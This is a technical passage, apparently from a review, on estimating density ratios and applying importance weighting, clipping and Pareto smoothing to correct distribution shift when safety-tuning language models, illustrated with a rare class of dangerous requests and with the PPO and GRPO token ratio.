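The overall KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.004 nats, far below 20, so there is no chasm between them. Rhodes and colleagues suggest watching for a training loss close to zero, but a classifier trained on two nearly identical samples will have a loss close to that of guessing. Neither the KL divergence nor the training loss would alert the developer to class A.

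A wrong ratio does less damage here than it appears to from the table. If the training sample happens to contain two class A prompts, giving each the estimated weight of 50 makes their total weight 100 out of 100,000, which is exactly the class's share of deployment. The true ratio of 100 would give the class twice that share. The estimation error cancels the sampling error, as long as the sample contains at least one class A prompt.

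A larger sample would help. With a million prompts from each distribution, the estimate would usually fall between about 60 and 250. Estimating a ratio requires only prompts, not responses or ratings, so a developer who drew the training set at random from a larger pool can use the whole pool.

In practice, however, a classifier is unlikely to recognise class A perfectly, because it has to identify these prompts from their embeddings. If the training sample contains no class A prompts, the estimated ratio depends on the model. A very flexible model may estimate an almost infinite ratio, while a smoother one will estimate a ratio close to that of neighbouring prompts, which may be ordinary chemistry questions with a ratio of 1.

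### Splitting the ratio into steps

Rhodes and colleagues propose replacing one easy classification problem with several harder ones. They place intermediate distributions u₁ to u_K between the target and the source and write the ratio as a product:

q/p = q/u₁ × u₁/u₂ × … × u_K/p

Telescoping estimates the ratio between target and source through a chain of intermediate distributions. To create examples of these distributions, it pairs target and source examples at random and either blends each pair in proportions that change along the chain, or takes some components from one example and the rest from the other. A classifier estimates the ratio between each distribution and the next, and multiplying these estimates gives the ratio between target and source.

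In the narrow-peak toy problem, three evenly spaced intermediates would each be about 32 times as wide as the one before. Each step would have a divergence of about 3 nats, for which exp(KL) is only 19. In the experiment, telescoping with 100 samples gave a better estimate than a single classifier with 100,000. It also recovered a divergence of 80 nats in 320 dimensions. Telescoping requires training several classifiers instead of one and searching for the right number and spacing of intermediates.

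A less obvious weakness is that each classifier trains on two neighbouring distributions, but the analyst evaluates all of them at the same input, which may be far from the data that most of them trained on. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but reported that it caused no problem in their experiments. A later paper by Srivastava and colleagues, co-written by Rhodes and Gutmann, shows that it can cause problems. With three intermediate distributions between two well-separated normal distributions, every classifier was accurate on its own training data. On examples from the target and source, the same classifiers' ratio estimates were clearly wrong, and so was the product of those estimates.

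Srivastava and colleagues' alternative is to train one classifier on all the distributions at once, with a class for the target, one for the source and one for each intermediate (or "auxiliary") distribution. The classifier gives input x a score h for each class. The probability of a class is proportional to the exponential of its score, so with equal class sizes the common factor cancels and

log w(x) = h_target(x) − h_source(x)

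This holds wherever any of the distributions has probability, so the analyst no longer evaluates a classifier outside its training data. The auxiliary distribution need not form a bridge either. A single broad distribution that covers both the target and the source is enough. In their tests this multinomial method was usually the most accurate:

| True KL divergence (nats) | Dimensions | One classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
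|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 356 | 1 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 100 | 40 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 80 | 320 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 240 | 320 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

In the one-dimensional test, the method estimated a divergence of 200 nats as 203, even though no realistic sample at that divergence contains a source example anywhere near the bulk of the target. It could do this because its scores were quadratic functions, and the log density of a normal distribution is exactly quadratic. The classifier could learn each curve where it had data, and the formula extended the curve to where it had none. Srivastava and colleagues also tested the quadratic model on distributions with heavier tails, and it held up fairly well, giving 49 for a true value of 51 and 114 for 103. With a neural network instead, the method also matched the true value on grids of handwritten characters. But all of these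 problems have a regular structure that carries over from one region to another, and nobody knows whether the ratio between two collections of prompts does. Srivastava and colleagues caution that they have no bounds on the error and that the choice of auxiliary distribution matters a great deal.

Probability-path methods take telescoping to its limit. Let p_t be a distribution that changes smoothly from the source at t = 0 to the target at t = 1. The product of ratios then becomes an integral:

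log w(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂/∂t log p_t(x) dt

The quantity inside the integral, the time score, is the rate at which the log density at x changes along the path. A network learns the time score from examples, and the analyst integrates it over t. The first such method was slow because its training loss required differentiating the network with respect to time. In *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025) fix a known endpoint, such as one target example. The time score of the path to that endpoint has a simple formula, so training becomes ordinary regression and runs several times faster. They also prove error guarantees. But the integral still needs the time score at x for every t, including stretches of the path where p_t rarely produces samples near x, so telescoping's mismatch remains in a milder form.

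### Flows and learned features

Antipov and colleagues train a flow, a model that gradually transforms random noise into data, instead of building a path between the two distributions. The flow takes a label that sets which distribution it produces. To estimate the log ratio at an input, they run the flow backwards from the input to noise and track how the log density under each label changes along the way. Both versions of the flow start from the same noise distribution, where the log ratio is zero, so the accumulated difference between these changes is the log ratio at the input. The trained model can compare any pair of labels, but it needs a second network to keep the calculation stable.

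In the comparison where the simple classifier did badly, the flow-based method was off by less than 0.2 nats for true divergences up to 40 nats. At 80 nats, its error was 1.2 nats with one setting and about 21 with two others. An analyst with real data would have trouble knowing which setting to trust, because there would be no true value to compare with.

Antipov and colleagues acknowledge that the method can become unstable when the distributions barely overlap, and they propose two checks. One is to plot a histogram of the estimated log ratios for each distribution and see whether the two overlap, as they should. The other is to run examples from one distribution backwards through the other distribution's flow and test whether the result looks like the original noise. These checks take little compute and should detect two distributions that are far apart. They would miss class A, because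 it makes up 100 of the 100,000 deployment prompts and would hardly change either histogram.

Choi and colleagues also use a flow, but only to prepare the data. Their flow maps both samples into one compact cloud, and a standard estimator then works on the transformed examples. Because the map is invertible, it scales both densities by the same factor at each point and leaves their ratio unchanged. The method improved the estimate for two normal distributions in two dimensions that were 9 nats apart.

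Srivastava and colleagues object that a map which preserves every ratio can't bring the distributions closer in the sense that matters. In their one-dimensional tests, the method estimated 15 nats when the true value was 200, and did worse than a plain classifier. The objection seems right about overlap, because an invertible map leaves the KL divergence unchanged, though it can make the ratio easier for a particular model to fit. Features that discard information, such as embeddings, can increase the overlap, but they can also hide a gap, as in the earlier chemistry example.

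### Ratios that cannot grow without limit

Another approach is to estimate something easier. The relative density ratio compares the target with a mixture in which a share α comes from the target itself:

q / [αq + (1 − α)p] = w / [αw + 1 − α]

The relative ratio can never exceed 1/α, and it is defined even where the source probability is zero. Xu, Wei and Ma use a mixture of equal parts, which keeps the ratio between 0 and 2. The improvement for class A looks large, because training counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give nearly the same relative ratios (2.00, 1.98, 1.96 and 1.94).

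These numbers are stable because large ordinary ratios all map to nearly the same relative ratio. A relative ratio of 1.98 corresponds to an ordinary ratio of 99, and one of 1.99 corresponds to 199, so an error of half a percent becomes a factor of two when the analyst converts back. If the analyst uses the relative ratio as the weight, class A gets a weight of about 2 instead of 100. That may be a sensible compromise, but the weighted data no longer represent the deployment distribution.

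*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (Xu, Yu and Huang, 2025) proves that neural networks trained with the least-squares or logistic loss can estimate ordinary ratios that have no upper limit, with error that shrinks at nearly the best possible rate, if very large ratios are rare enough under the source. Their probability must fall at least exponentially with size. The network's maximum output must also rise with the sample size, because a maximum that is too low excludes the true ratio and one that is too high lets in too much noise.

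Liu and colleagues need a weaker condition, that the ratio raised to some power greater than two has a finite average. They estimate the relative ratio, cap it just below its upper limit and convert the result back to an ordinary ratio. They work with the relative ratio because their kernel methods can represent only bounded functions. The ratio of N(1, 1) to N(0, 1) meets their condition, although its tail is too heavy for Xu, Yu and Huang's. The ratio of N(0, 2) to N(0, 1), the earlier example with an infinite second moment, meets neither condition.

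These results show that unbounded ratios can be estimated, but they give convergence rates, not the size of the error for a given sample. Xu, Yu and Huang also average the error over a whole distribution. If an estimator wrongly gave class A a ratio of 50 but got everything else right, its mean squared error over the source would be only 0.025.

### Why no method fills an empty region

Telescoping, the multinomial classifier and the path-based methods can all help with thin overlap when the log ratio follows a regular pattern across the gap, because they fit that pattern using examples from both sides and synthetic ones in between. Class A has no such pattern. Suppose the developer adds an intermediate distribution in which class A makes up 0.0001 of prompts, or 10 in 100,000, and the training sample contains k class A prompts. The estimated ratio of deployment to intermediate is 100/10,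 and the estimated ratio of intermediate to training is 10/k. Their product is 100/k, the same estimate the developer had without the extra step.

A training sample with no examples of a class can't determine the density ratio for that class. Suppose two training distributions differ only in the probability of class A, which is one in ten million in the first and one in a billion in the second. If class A has a probability of one in a thousand in the numerator distribution, the true ratios are 10,000 and a million. But at least 99% of the time, a sample of 100,000 prompts from either training distribution contains no class A prompts, and nothing in such a sample shows which distribution it came from. An estimator that relies on these samples must therefore treat the two cases alike, and any finite ratio it produces for class A comes from its assumptions about smoothness or shape.

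In a region the source doesn't cover, the density ratio has no finite value. An analyst can still train a classifier there on blended or auxiliary examples, but the analyst made those examples, so they carry no information about how the source behaves. The relative ratio does have a correct value there, 1/α. A developer can infer from this value that the inputs come only from the target, but has no source examples there to weight.

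## What importance weighting can and cannot correct

If the developer knows every density ratio exactly, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target. Even so, weighting can produce a worse model than training on the unweighted data, and it may do nothing for class A, the rare dangerous request with a ratio of 100.

### When the weights matter

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proves that, with plenty of data, density ratios are the best weights if the model can't represent the truth, and equal weights are best if it can. With a moderate amount of data, the best weights lie in between.

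The best straight-line fit to the curve y = x² is y = 1 when inputs follow the source distribution, N(0, 1), and y = 2x when they follow the target distribution, N(1, 1). On the target, the first line has a mean squared error of 7 and the second has 2. An unweighted fit approaches y = 1 as source data accumulate, so more source data cannot remove the extra error. An importance-weighted fit approaches y = 2x.

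Suppose the true relationship is a straight line plus random noise. Both fits then converge to the right line, and weighting only makes the result noisier. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) gives a large-sample formula for the variance at any strength of weighting. By that formula, the weighted line's extra error on the target in this example is 2.7 times that of the unweighted line, which is equivalent to losing 63% of the data. If the target is centred on 2 instead of 1, the factor is 55. Both factors equal the second moment of the ratio, so the effective sample size, usually a rule of thumb, is exact here.

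A developer rarely knows whether the model is right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit several models, with weighting strengths from none to full, and average their predictions. They prove that if the model is wrong, this average does as well as the best possible mix for large samples. If the model is right, a suitable penalty moves the average towards the unweighted fit.

Class A shows why weights have little effect on a very flexible model. If the model has a separate parameter for class A, only the class A examples determine its value. If there is just one such example, the parameter takes the same value whether the example is counted once or a hundred times. The weight matters only if fitting class A better means fitting other prompts worse.

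In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove that if the model can represent the truth, no method beats ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, even when the density ratio is unbounded. They argue that modern models are expressive enough to come close to meeting this condition. The error still depends on the density ratio, though. For a model with one parameter for class A and one for everything else, the error in their theorem is proportional to (100 + 0.999)/n. Nearly all of it comes from class A's ratio of 100, which the method never calculates.

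The theorem also requires a sample size that, for logistic regression, grows at least as the fourth power of the number of parameters. A model with 1,000 parameters would need about a trillion examples, ignoring constant factors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may be much higher than necessary, but a language model with billions of parameters is well outside what the theorem covers.

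Even a flexible model may be unable to represent the true function. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) studies kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible curve while penalising roughness. If the family of curves doesn't contain the true function, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the source and the weighted fit to the best one for the target, just as with straight lines. In one of the paper's examples, the curves are smooth but the true function jumps. The boundary between requests a model should answer and requests it should refuse could well be a jump of this kind, since changing one word can move a request across it.

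### Error bounds and failures with exact weights

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how far the weighted loss can be from the truth when the ratio is known. Take one fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1, and a ratio that never exceeds B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

target loss ≤ weighted loss + 2B log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_p[w²] log(1/δ)/n)

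For class A, the bound has B = 100, n = 100,000 and a second moment of 1.098. At 95% confidence, the two extra terms are 0.002 and 0.008, so the target loss is at most 0.01 above the weighted loss. If the developer picks the best of a million candidate models, log(1/δ) becomes log(1,000,000/δ) and the margin rises to 0.03.

These are good guarantees for the average loss, but a model could fail on every class A prompt, show no failures in the weighted training sample, and still be well within the margin.

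For unbounded ratios with a finite second moment, Cortes and colleagues prove a weaker bound:

target loss ≤ weighted loss + 2^(5/4) × √E_p[w²] × [(k log(2en/k) + log(4/δ))/n]^(3/8)

Here k is the pseudo-dimension of the family of models, a measure of its flexibility. With a target one standard deviation from the source and k = 2, the margin is 0.41 for 10,000 examples and 0.08 for a million. They also prove a lower bound that depends on the second moment, which shows that the second moment is not just an artefact of the method. If the ratios are bounded, the sample is large enough and the family includes a model that is always wrong, then with a fixed probability the error for some model in the family is at least √((E_p[w²] − 1)/(4n)). That probability is below 1%, so the result doesn't describe a typical sample.

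The second moment was infinite in the earlier example with a source of N(0, 1) and a target of N(0, 2). To see why, let the target be N(0, v). The density ratio is

w(x) = (1/√v) × exp[(1 − 1/v)x²/2]

The second moment is the integral of w(x)² times the source density. Squaring the ratio doubles its exponent to (1 − 1/v)x², and the source density contributes −x²/2, so the integrand is proportional to exp[−(1/v − 1/2)x²]. This shrinks as x moves away from zero only if 1/v is greater than 1/2, so the second moment is finite only if the target variance is less than twice the source variance. It then equals 1/√(v(2 − v)).

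The second moment of the ratio is a harmless 1.15 when the target variance v is 1.5, but it rises to 2.3 at v = 1.9 and 7.1 at v = 1.99. Second moments multiply across independent dimensions, so a target variance of 1.5 in each of 100 dimensions gives a second moment of about 1.8 million. A target narrower than the source is much safer because the ratio is then bounded. Other things being equal, a developer should therefore prefer training data that vary more than the deployment data.

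An experiment by Cortes and colleagues shows the effect of crossing this limit. Their source and target are each an equal mixture of two bell curves in the plane. In both, one curve is centred on the origin. The other is centred two units to the right of the origin in the source and two units above it in the target. Points within one unit of the origin are positive, and the model has to separate them from the rest with a straight line that touches the unit circle. No line can do this perfectly, so Shimodaira's result favours weighting here. When the target variance was 1.8 times the source variance, the error fell fairly quickly as the sample grew. When it was 11 times the source variance, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples, even though every weight was exact.

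In the first of two further cases of failure, source and target share a centre but have standard deviations of 1 and 10. The source covers the middle of the target, but the weight of the most extreme source example grows roughly as n^0.99, almost as fast as the sample size n, so adding data hardly reduces that example's influence. About 69% of the target lies more than four units from the centre, where a source sample of 10,000 usually has one example or none.

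In the second case, the two distributions are equally wide but far apart. If the target is centred on 10, a sample of 10,000 source examples will typically have no weight above 0.0001. The weighted average then gives a probability close to zero for both an event and its opposite. Dividing the weights by their sum makes the two probabilities add up to 1, but a single example then usually has most of the weight.

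### When an unweighted fit is nearly optimal

With bounded ratios, a flexible model may not need the weights. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, prove that unweighted kernel ridge regression is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case error, provided that the true curve belongs to the fitted family. The developer needs to know only the maximum ratio, B, to set the strength of the roughness penalty. For a family of curves with D free parameters, the error is proportional to B × D × log(n)/n.

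With n training examples and a maximum density ratio of B, the error is roughly what n/B examples drawn directly from the target would give. For class A, 100,000 training prompts with a maximum ratio of 100 are equivalent to about 1,000 deployment prompts. On average, one of those 1,000 belongs to class A, the same number as in the training set. "Near-optimal" here means that no other method could do much better in the worst case, but the error can still be large.

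The penalty has to be weaker when the maximum ratio is larger. For one common family of kernels, the right penalty at a maximum ratio of 8 is half what it would be without a shift. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out source data will therefore tend to smooth too much, which flattens the curve where source examples are scarce. Ma and colleagues show that a related method can fail badly for this reason. It minimises the unweighted error over curves no rougher than the true one, a restriction that is harmless when source and target are the same. Under covariate shift, there are problems where the maximum ratio grows with the sample size and this method's error never falls to zero, while the error of ridge regression does.

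If the ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment V², Ma and colleagues truncate the weights at √(nV²), which adds a little bias but lowers the variance. The error of their method shrinks at nearly the best possible rate. With 10,000 examples and a second moment of 2.7, the limit is about 165. For the target one standard deviation away, only about one source example in 100 million has a weight that large, so the limit almost never applies. In *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, Feng, He and colleagues (2023) extend these results to other losses, including those for yes-or-no classification, which is closer to a decision to answer or refuse. They find that the unweighted method is suboptimal when only the second moment is bounded.

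### Combining weights with a model of the outcome

A developer can also reduce dependence on the ratio by training a pilot model on the source and using it to predict outcomes for unlabelled target inputs. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) cites a 2012 analysis by Yu and Szepesvári in which such plug-in estimates, used alone, generally converged more slowly than one popular kind of weighting.

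Doubly robust methods combine the two. In the version that Kato and colleagues introduced, the estimated target loss of a candidate model f, given a pilot model g, is

target average of (g − f)² + weighted source average of [(y − f)² − (g − f)²]

If the ratio is right, the two (g − f)² terms cancel on average and leave the ordinary weighted loss, so errors in the pilot don't bias the loss. If the pilot is right, the term in square brackets averages to the noise in y, which is the same for every candidate, so errors in the ratio don't change which candidate has the lowest average loss.

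Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, proved the first finite-sample error bounds for the doubly robust method. The leading term is four times the product of the ratio's error and the pilot's error, so halving either error halves the term. If each error shrinks as n^(−0.3), then with 10,000 examples each is about 0.06 and their product is about 0.004. The paper's 2026 version notes that the bound for plain weighting contains the ratio's error by itself, and that the doubly robust method does better when the two exponents (0.3 each in this example) add up to more than 1/2.

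The rest of the bound is much less encouraging for large ratios. One term is proportional to the largest estimated ratio divided by the square root of the sample size. If that ratio is 100 and there are 100,000 examples from each distribution, this term alone is about 22, although the error can't exceed 4. The real error may be far smaller, but the bound doesn't establish that. The bound also assumes that the model can represent the truth, which is when weights are least needed.

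The two errors can also occur in the same place. If the training set contains no class A prompts, the pilot has to extrapolate the right response from other prompts. The weighted part of the formula can't correct that extrapolation, because there is no class A example to compare it with.

### Deep networks can outgrow the weights

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested weights on neural networks that could fit their training data perfectly. In their main experiment, they trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. By the end, that number had no clear relationship to the weights.

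The networks also largely agreed on how to classify individual images. For each of 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over networks trained from nine random starts, and on average 82% of these votes agreed on an image. Within a single weighting, 78% of the networks agreed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because voting removes some of the randomness, but changing the weights didn't produce a different kind of classifier.

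A model with two training points shows why. Put a positive example with weight 100 at x = 1 and a negative one with weight 1 at x = −1, and let the model's score be ax + b. With exponential loss, which behaves like the usual logistic loss once the model fits the data well, training minimises

100 × exp(−a − b) + exp(−a + b)

For any slope a, the best b is log(100)/2, or 2.3, so the decision boundary is at x = −2.3/a. When a is 5, the weight has moved the boundary to −0.46, almost halfway to the negative example. But when the model can separate the data, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so a keeps growing. When a reaches 50, the boundary is at −0.046, and it continues towards the midpoint, where it would have been without weights.

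This also explains why regularisation can preserve the effect. An L2 penalty, which increases the loss as parameters get larger, stops a from growing and so leaves the boundary off centre. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty restored part of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also preserved some of the effect, though they couldn't establish why. This complicates the developer's task, because the strength of the correction then depends on the L2 penalty as well as on the density ratio.

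The weights might have little effect because cats and dogs have clear right answers, so a good network doesn't have to trade errors on some images against errors on others. To test this, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels. The weights still had little effect, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too. Removing examples of one class did change the network's predictions, but weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance.

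*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that, for a linear model and separable data, bounded weights change the speed of training but not the boundary it eventually reaches. If only part of the data is separable, the weights do determine the solution on the rest. Convergence is also very slow. The bound on the remaining distance shrinks as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound.

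The weights can therefore affect a model trained for an ordinary length of time. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Stopping early would preserve some of the correction, but how much depends on when training stops.

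The BERT test is only a loose guide to safety tuning. Its weights depended on the label, whereas correcting covariate shift requires weights that depend on the input. Its task also had only two possible answers, while a chat model writes whole responses. If the training data contain several acceptable responses to one prompt, no model can assign probability 1 to all of them, so the data are not separable in the relevant sense and the weights may keep some influence.

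### Whether the right response stays fixed

Even exact weights rely on the covariate shift assumption. For safety labels (the recorded judgements of what the model should do), that assumption holds only in some cases.

Importance weighting can often correct for a change of language. Translating a request for malware from English into Zulu changes the input but not the right response, so weighting is valid as long as the training set contains some Zulu. Weighting can fail for questions that depend on local law, because the right answer to "Can I carry this knife?" may change from one country to the next, and the text may not reveal where the user is.

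A change in who is asking can break the assumption even when the wording of a request stays the same, as with the earlier question about a sedative. Suppose people ask for a script that finds weak passwords on a network, and the model should answer only administrators testing their own systems. These administrators make up 80% of those who ask in the training data but only 30% in deployment, so a model that always answers is wrong 20% of the time in training and 70% in deployment. If x is only the text of the request, every copy of it has the same density ratio, so weighting leaves the estimated error for this request at 20%.

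Recording who is asking would solve the problem in principle. If the request is equally common in training and deployment, the ratio is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, for administrators and 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, for everyone else. The weighted error is then 0.2 × 3.5, or 70%, which is correct. But every detail that the developer adds to x makes it easier to tell the two distributions apart. If the training data contain no requests from a kind of user or product that appears in deployment, recording that detail stops the label from changing but leaves no examples to reweight. Real systems also often can't verify who the user is.

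Lee and Ma need only a weaker form of the assumption, in which the average outcome for a given input stays the same. This helps with graded labels. If raters score harmfulness from 1 to 10, raters in deployment can disagree more than raters in training did, as long as the average score for each input is the same. It doesn't help with a choice between answering and refusing, because the average of a yes-or-no label already determines how often each answer is right.

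The assumption is probably most reliable for the most extreme requests. Almost no user or setting would justify a public chatbot giving full instructions for making a nerve agent. The assumption is less reliable for security tools, drug doses and other subjects with both ordinary and harmful uses. If a developer changes its policy after collecting the labels, some of them become wrong, and weighting the inputs cannot correct them.

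### One wrong label with a weight of 100

Raters label some examples wrongly from the start. Such a mistake has a weight of about 1 on an ordinary prompt, but a weight of 100 on the single class A example in a training set of 100,000, where it is also the only evidence about the class. If the developer uses this example to test a model that correctly refuses class A, the estimated failure rate for the class is 100% instead of zero.

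In training, the damage depends on which other prompts the model treats the same way. Suppose the model can't distinguish the class A example from 20 other prompts, each with a weight of about 1, so it must give all 21 the same probability of refusal. The logistic loss is lowest when that probability equals the share of the total weight on prompts labelled "refuse".

| Right response to the 20 other prompts | Label on the class A example | Probability of refusal, unweighted | Probability of refusal, weighted |
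|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse (correct) | 100% | 100% |
| Refuse | Answer (wrong) | 95% | 17% |
| Answer | Refuse (correct) | 5% | 83% |
| Answer | Answer (wrong) | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the model would have handled class A well without weighting, by copying its response to similar dangerous prompts. Weighting turns one rater's mistake into a failure on every class A prompt. The third row is the case weighting is meant for. The model now refuses most class A prompts, but it also refuses 83% of the harmless prompts it can't tell apart from them.

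A class with more examples is less sensitive to labeling errors. If ten of a million training prompts come from class A, one wrong label accounts for a tenth of the class's weight. If raters mislabel 1% of prompts, the chance of at least one wrong label among the ten is about 10%, compared with 1% for a single example, but one mistake can no longer reverse the evidence for the whole class. Because so few examples have weights this large, a developer can also have several people check each one.

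## Clipping and flattening weights

A weight of 100 on one example makes an estimate noisy even when the label is right, so analysts usually limit large weights. Any such limit mainly reduces the influence of inputs with little data. Reinforcement learning of language models applies a similar limit to the response ratio, where it affects unlikely responses whether or not the prompt is unusual.

### What a cap removes

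Truncation replaces each weight w with min(w, c), where c is a cap that the analyst chooses. The weighted average then falls short of the true target loss by

E_p[w × loss] − E_p[min(w, c) × loss] = E_p[(w − c)₊ × loss]

Here (w − c)₊ is the amount by which the ratio w exceeds the cap c, or zero if it doesn't. Only inputs with ratios above c therefore contribute to the bias.

Class A, the rare dangerous request, makes up 0.00001 of training prompts and 0.001 of deployment prompts, so its ratio is 100. A cap of 10 reduces its share of the weighted data to 0.0001. If the model fails on every class A prompt, the estimated overall failure rate is then 0.09 percentage points too low. The bias is much larger when the region with little training data is a large part of the target. In the Gaussian example with a target three standard deviations away, a cap of 10 removes 65% of the target's total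 weight.

In return, the cap reduces noise. With 100,000 training prompts and a model that fails on the whole class, the cap slightly lowers the typical error in the class's contribution to the failure rate, from 0.100 to 0.091 percentage points. With a million prompts, it raises the error from 0.032 to 0.090 points.

The cap should therefore rise with the sample size. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* describes Ionides's 2008 rule, which sets the cap at the average ratio times the square root of the sample size. For 100,000 prompts, the cap is about 316, so class A keeps its full weight.

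The effective sample size is a poor guide to choosing a cap. In the class A example, a cap of 10 raises it from 91% of the sample to 99.9%, and a cap of 1 would raise it further.

### Flattening, trimming and Pareto smoothing

Flattening raises every weight to a power γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, a weight of 100 becomes 10, a weight of 4 becomes 2 and a weight of 0.25 becomes 0.5. Shimodaira studied flattened weights for samples of moderate size, and some methods for training reward models also flatten their weights.

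In the Gaussian example, flattening the weights by raising them to the power γ has the same effect, after rescaling, as moving the centre of the target from m to γm. With m = 3 and γ = 0.5, the effective size of a sample of 10,000 rises from 1.2 to about 1,050, but the weighted data now represent a target centred on 1.5 instead of 3.

Trimming drops examples whose ratio exceeds the limit. Self-normalisation divides all the weights by their sum, which is useful when the analyst knows the ratio only up to a constant factor. Self-normalisation introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, but one example can still dominate the estimate.

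| Method | Weight at a ratio of 100 | Weight at a ratio of 4 | Class A's share of the weighted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 100 | 4 | 0.001 |
| Truncation at 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Flattening with γ = 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| Trimming above 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The relative density ratio works like a smooth cap at 1/α.

Pareto smoothing fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, to the largest weights (about 300 of 10,000). It then replaces each of these weights with the fitted value for its rank, capped at the largest original weight. This usually causes less bias than truncation, because the largest weights stay spread out.

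The fit also produces a diagnostic called k-hat, an estimate of the tail's shape parameter k. A larger k means a heavier tail.

| k-hat | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The ratios have finite variance, though plain weighting gets much noisier close to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but Pareto smoothing still gives useful estimates |
| Above 0.7 | Convergence is too slow to be practical, and the error estimates are unreliable |

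If the source is N(0, 1) and the target is N(0, v) with v > 1, the probability that the ratio exceeds a large number t falls roughly as t^(−v/(v − 1)). A Pareto tail falls as t^(−1/k), so k = 1 − 1/v. This means k passes 0.5 when the target variance is twice the source variance, and 0.7 when it is about 3.3 times as large. The experiment by Cortes and colleagues fits these thresholds, since k is 0.44 where weighting worked and 0.91 where it failed.

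Class A has no tail of this kind. If the sample contains one class A prompt, the 949 largest of the 100,000 weights consist of one weight of 100 and 948 weights of 0.999, so there is no smooth curve to fit. If the sample contains none, k-hat can't detect the missing class. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* recommends also computing k-hat for the ratio multiplied by the quantity of interest, but that doesn't help with a class missing from the sample.

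### The token ratio in PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are two common algorithms for the reinforcement learning stage of tuning. The developer samples a batch of responses from the model, scores them and then updates the model several times on the same batch. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that produced the responses. Both algorithms therefore compute a ratio for each token:

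r = probability of the token under the current model / probability under the model that sampled it

Unlike the one in the KL penalty, this ratio compares the current model with a version from only a few updates earlier, and it returns to about 1 whenever the developer samples a new batch.

Each token also has an advantage A, which is positive if the response did better than expected and negative if it did worse. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation and gives every token in a response the same result. Training then maximises the average of

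min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A)

where clip moves r to the nearest limit if it lies outside the range. The original algorithms use equal limits, often 0.2. DAPO, a 2025 variant, raised the upper one, and 0.28 is now a common choice.

The clip sets a token's gradient to zero when A is positive and r is above 1.28, or when A is negative and r is below 0.8. Raising the token's probability further in the first case, or lowering it further in the second, does not increase the objective. Because the gradient is zero, the clip is more like trimming than truncation.

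The clip leaves other extreme ratios unchanged. For example, if a token in a penalised response has a ratio of 5, its gradient stays at five times the usual size. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) proposes an additional limit for this case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that the clip also has no effect at the first update on a batch if the old and new probabilities match exactly, because every ratio is then 1.

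The limits mostly constrain unlikely tokens. A token that had a probability of 0.001 when the model sampled it reaches the upper limit at 0.00128. A token that started at 0.9 can never reach it, because its probability would have to be 1.152. Language models compute probabilities from raw scores, and adding 0.25 to a token's score raises a probability of 0.001 to 0.00128 but a probability of 0.9 to only 0.92.

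*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives the general pattern for small updates, in which the variance of the ratio is proportional to (1 − probability)². The exponent fitted to training data was 1.90, close to the predicted 2. By this formula, the ratio's standard deviation is only 11% larger for a token with probability 0.001 than for one with probability 0.1. The clip therefore separates likely tokens from unlikely ones, but treats moderately and extremely unlikely tokens much alike.

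### Which tokens the clip blocks

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model to give shorter answers to mathematics problems. The clip blocked about 1% of tokens. On average, these had lower probability than the rest, and those at the upper limit also had higher entropy, meaning the model was less certain what to write next. Many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper limit stopped the model's outputs from becoming too uniform.

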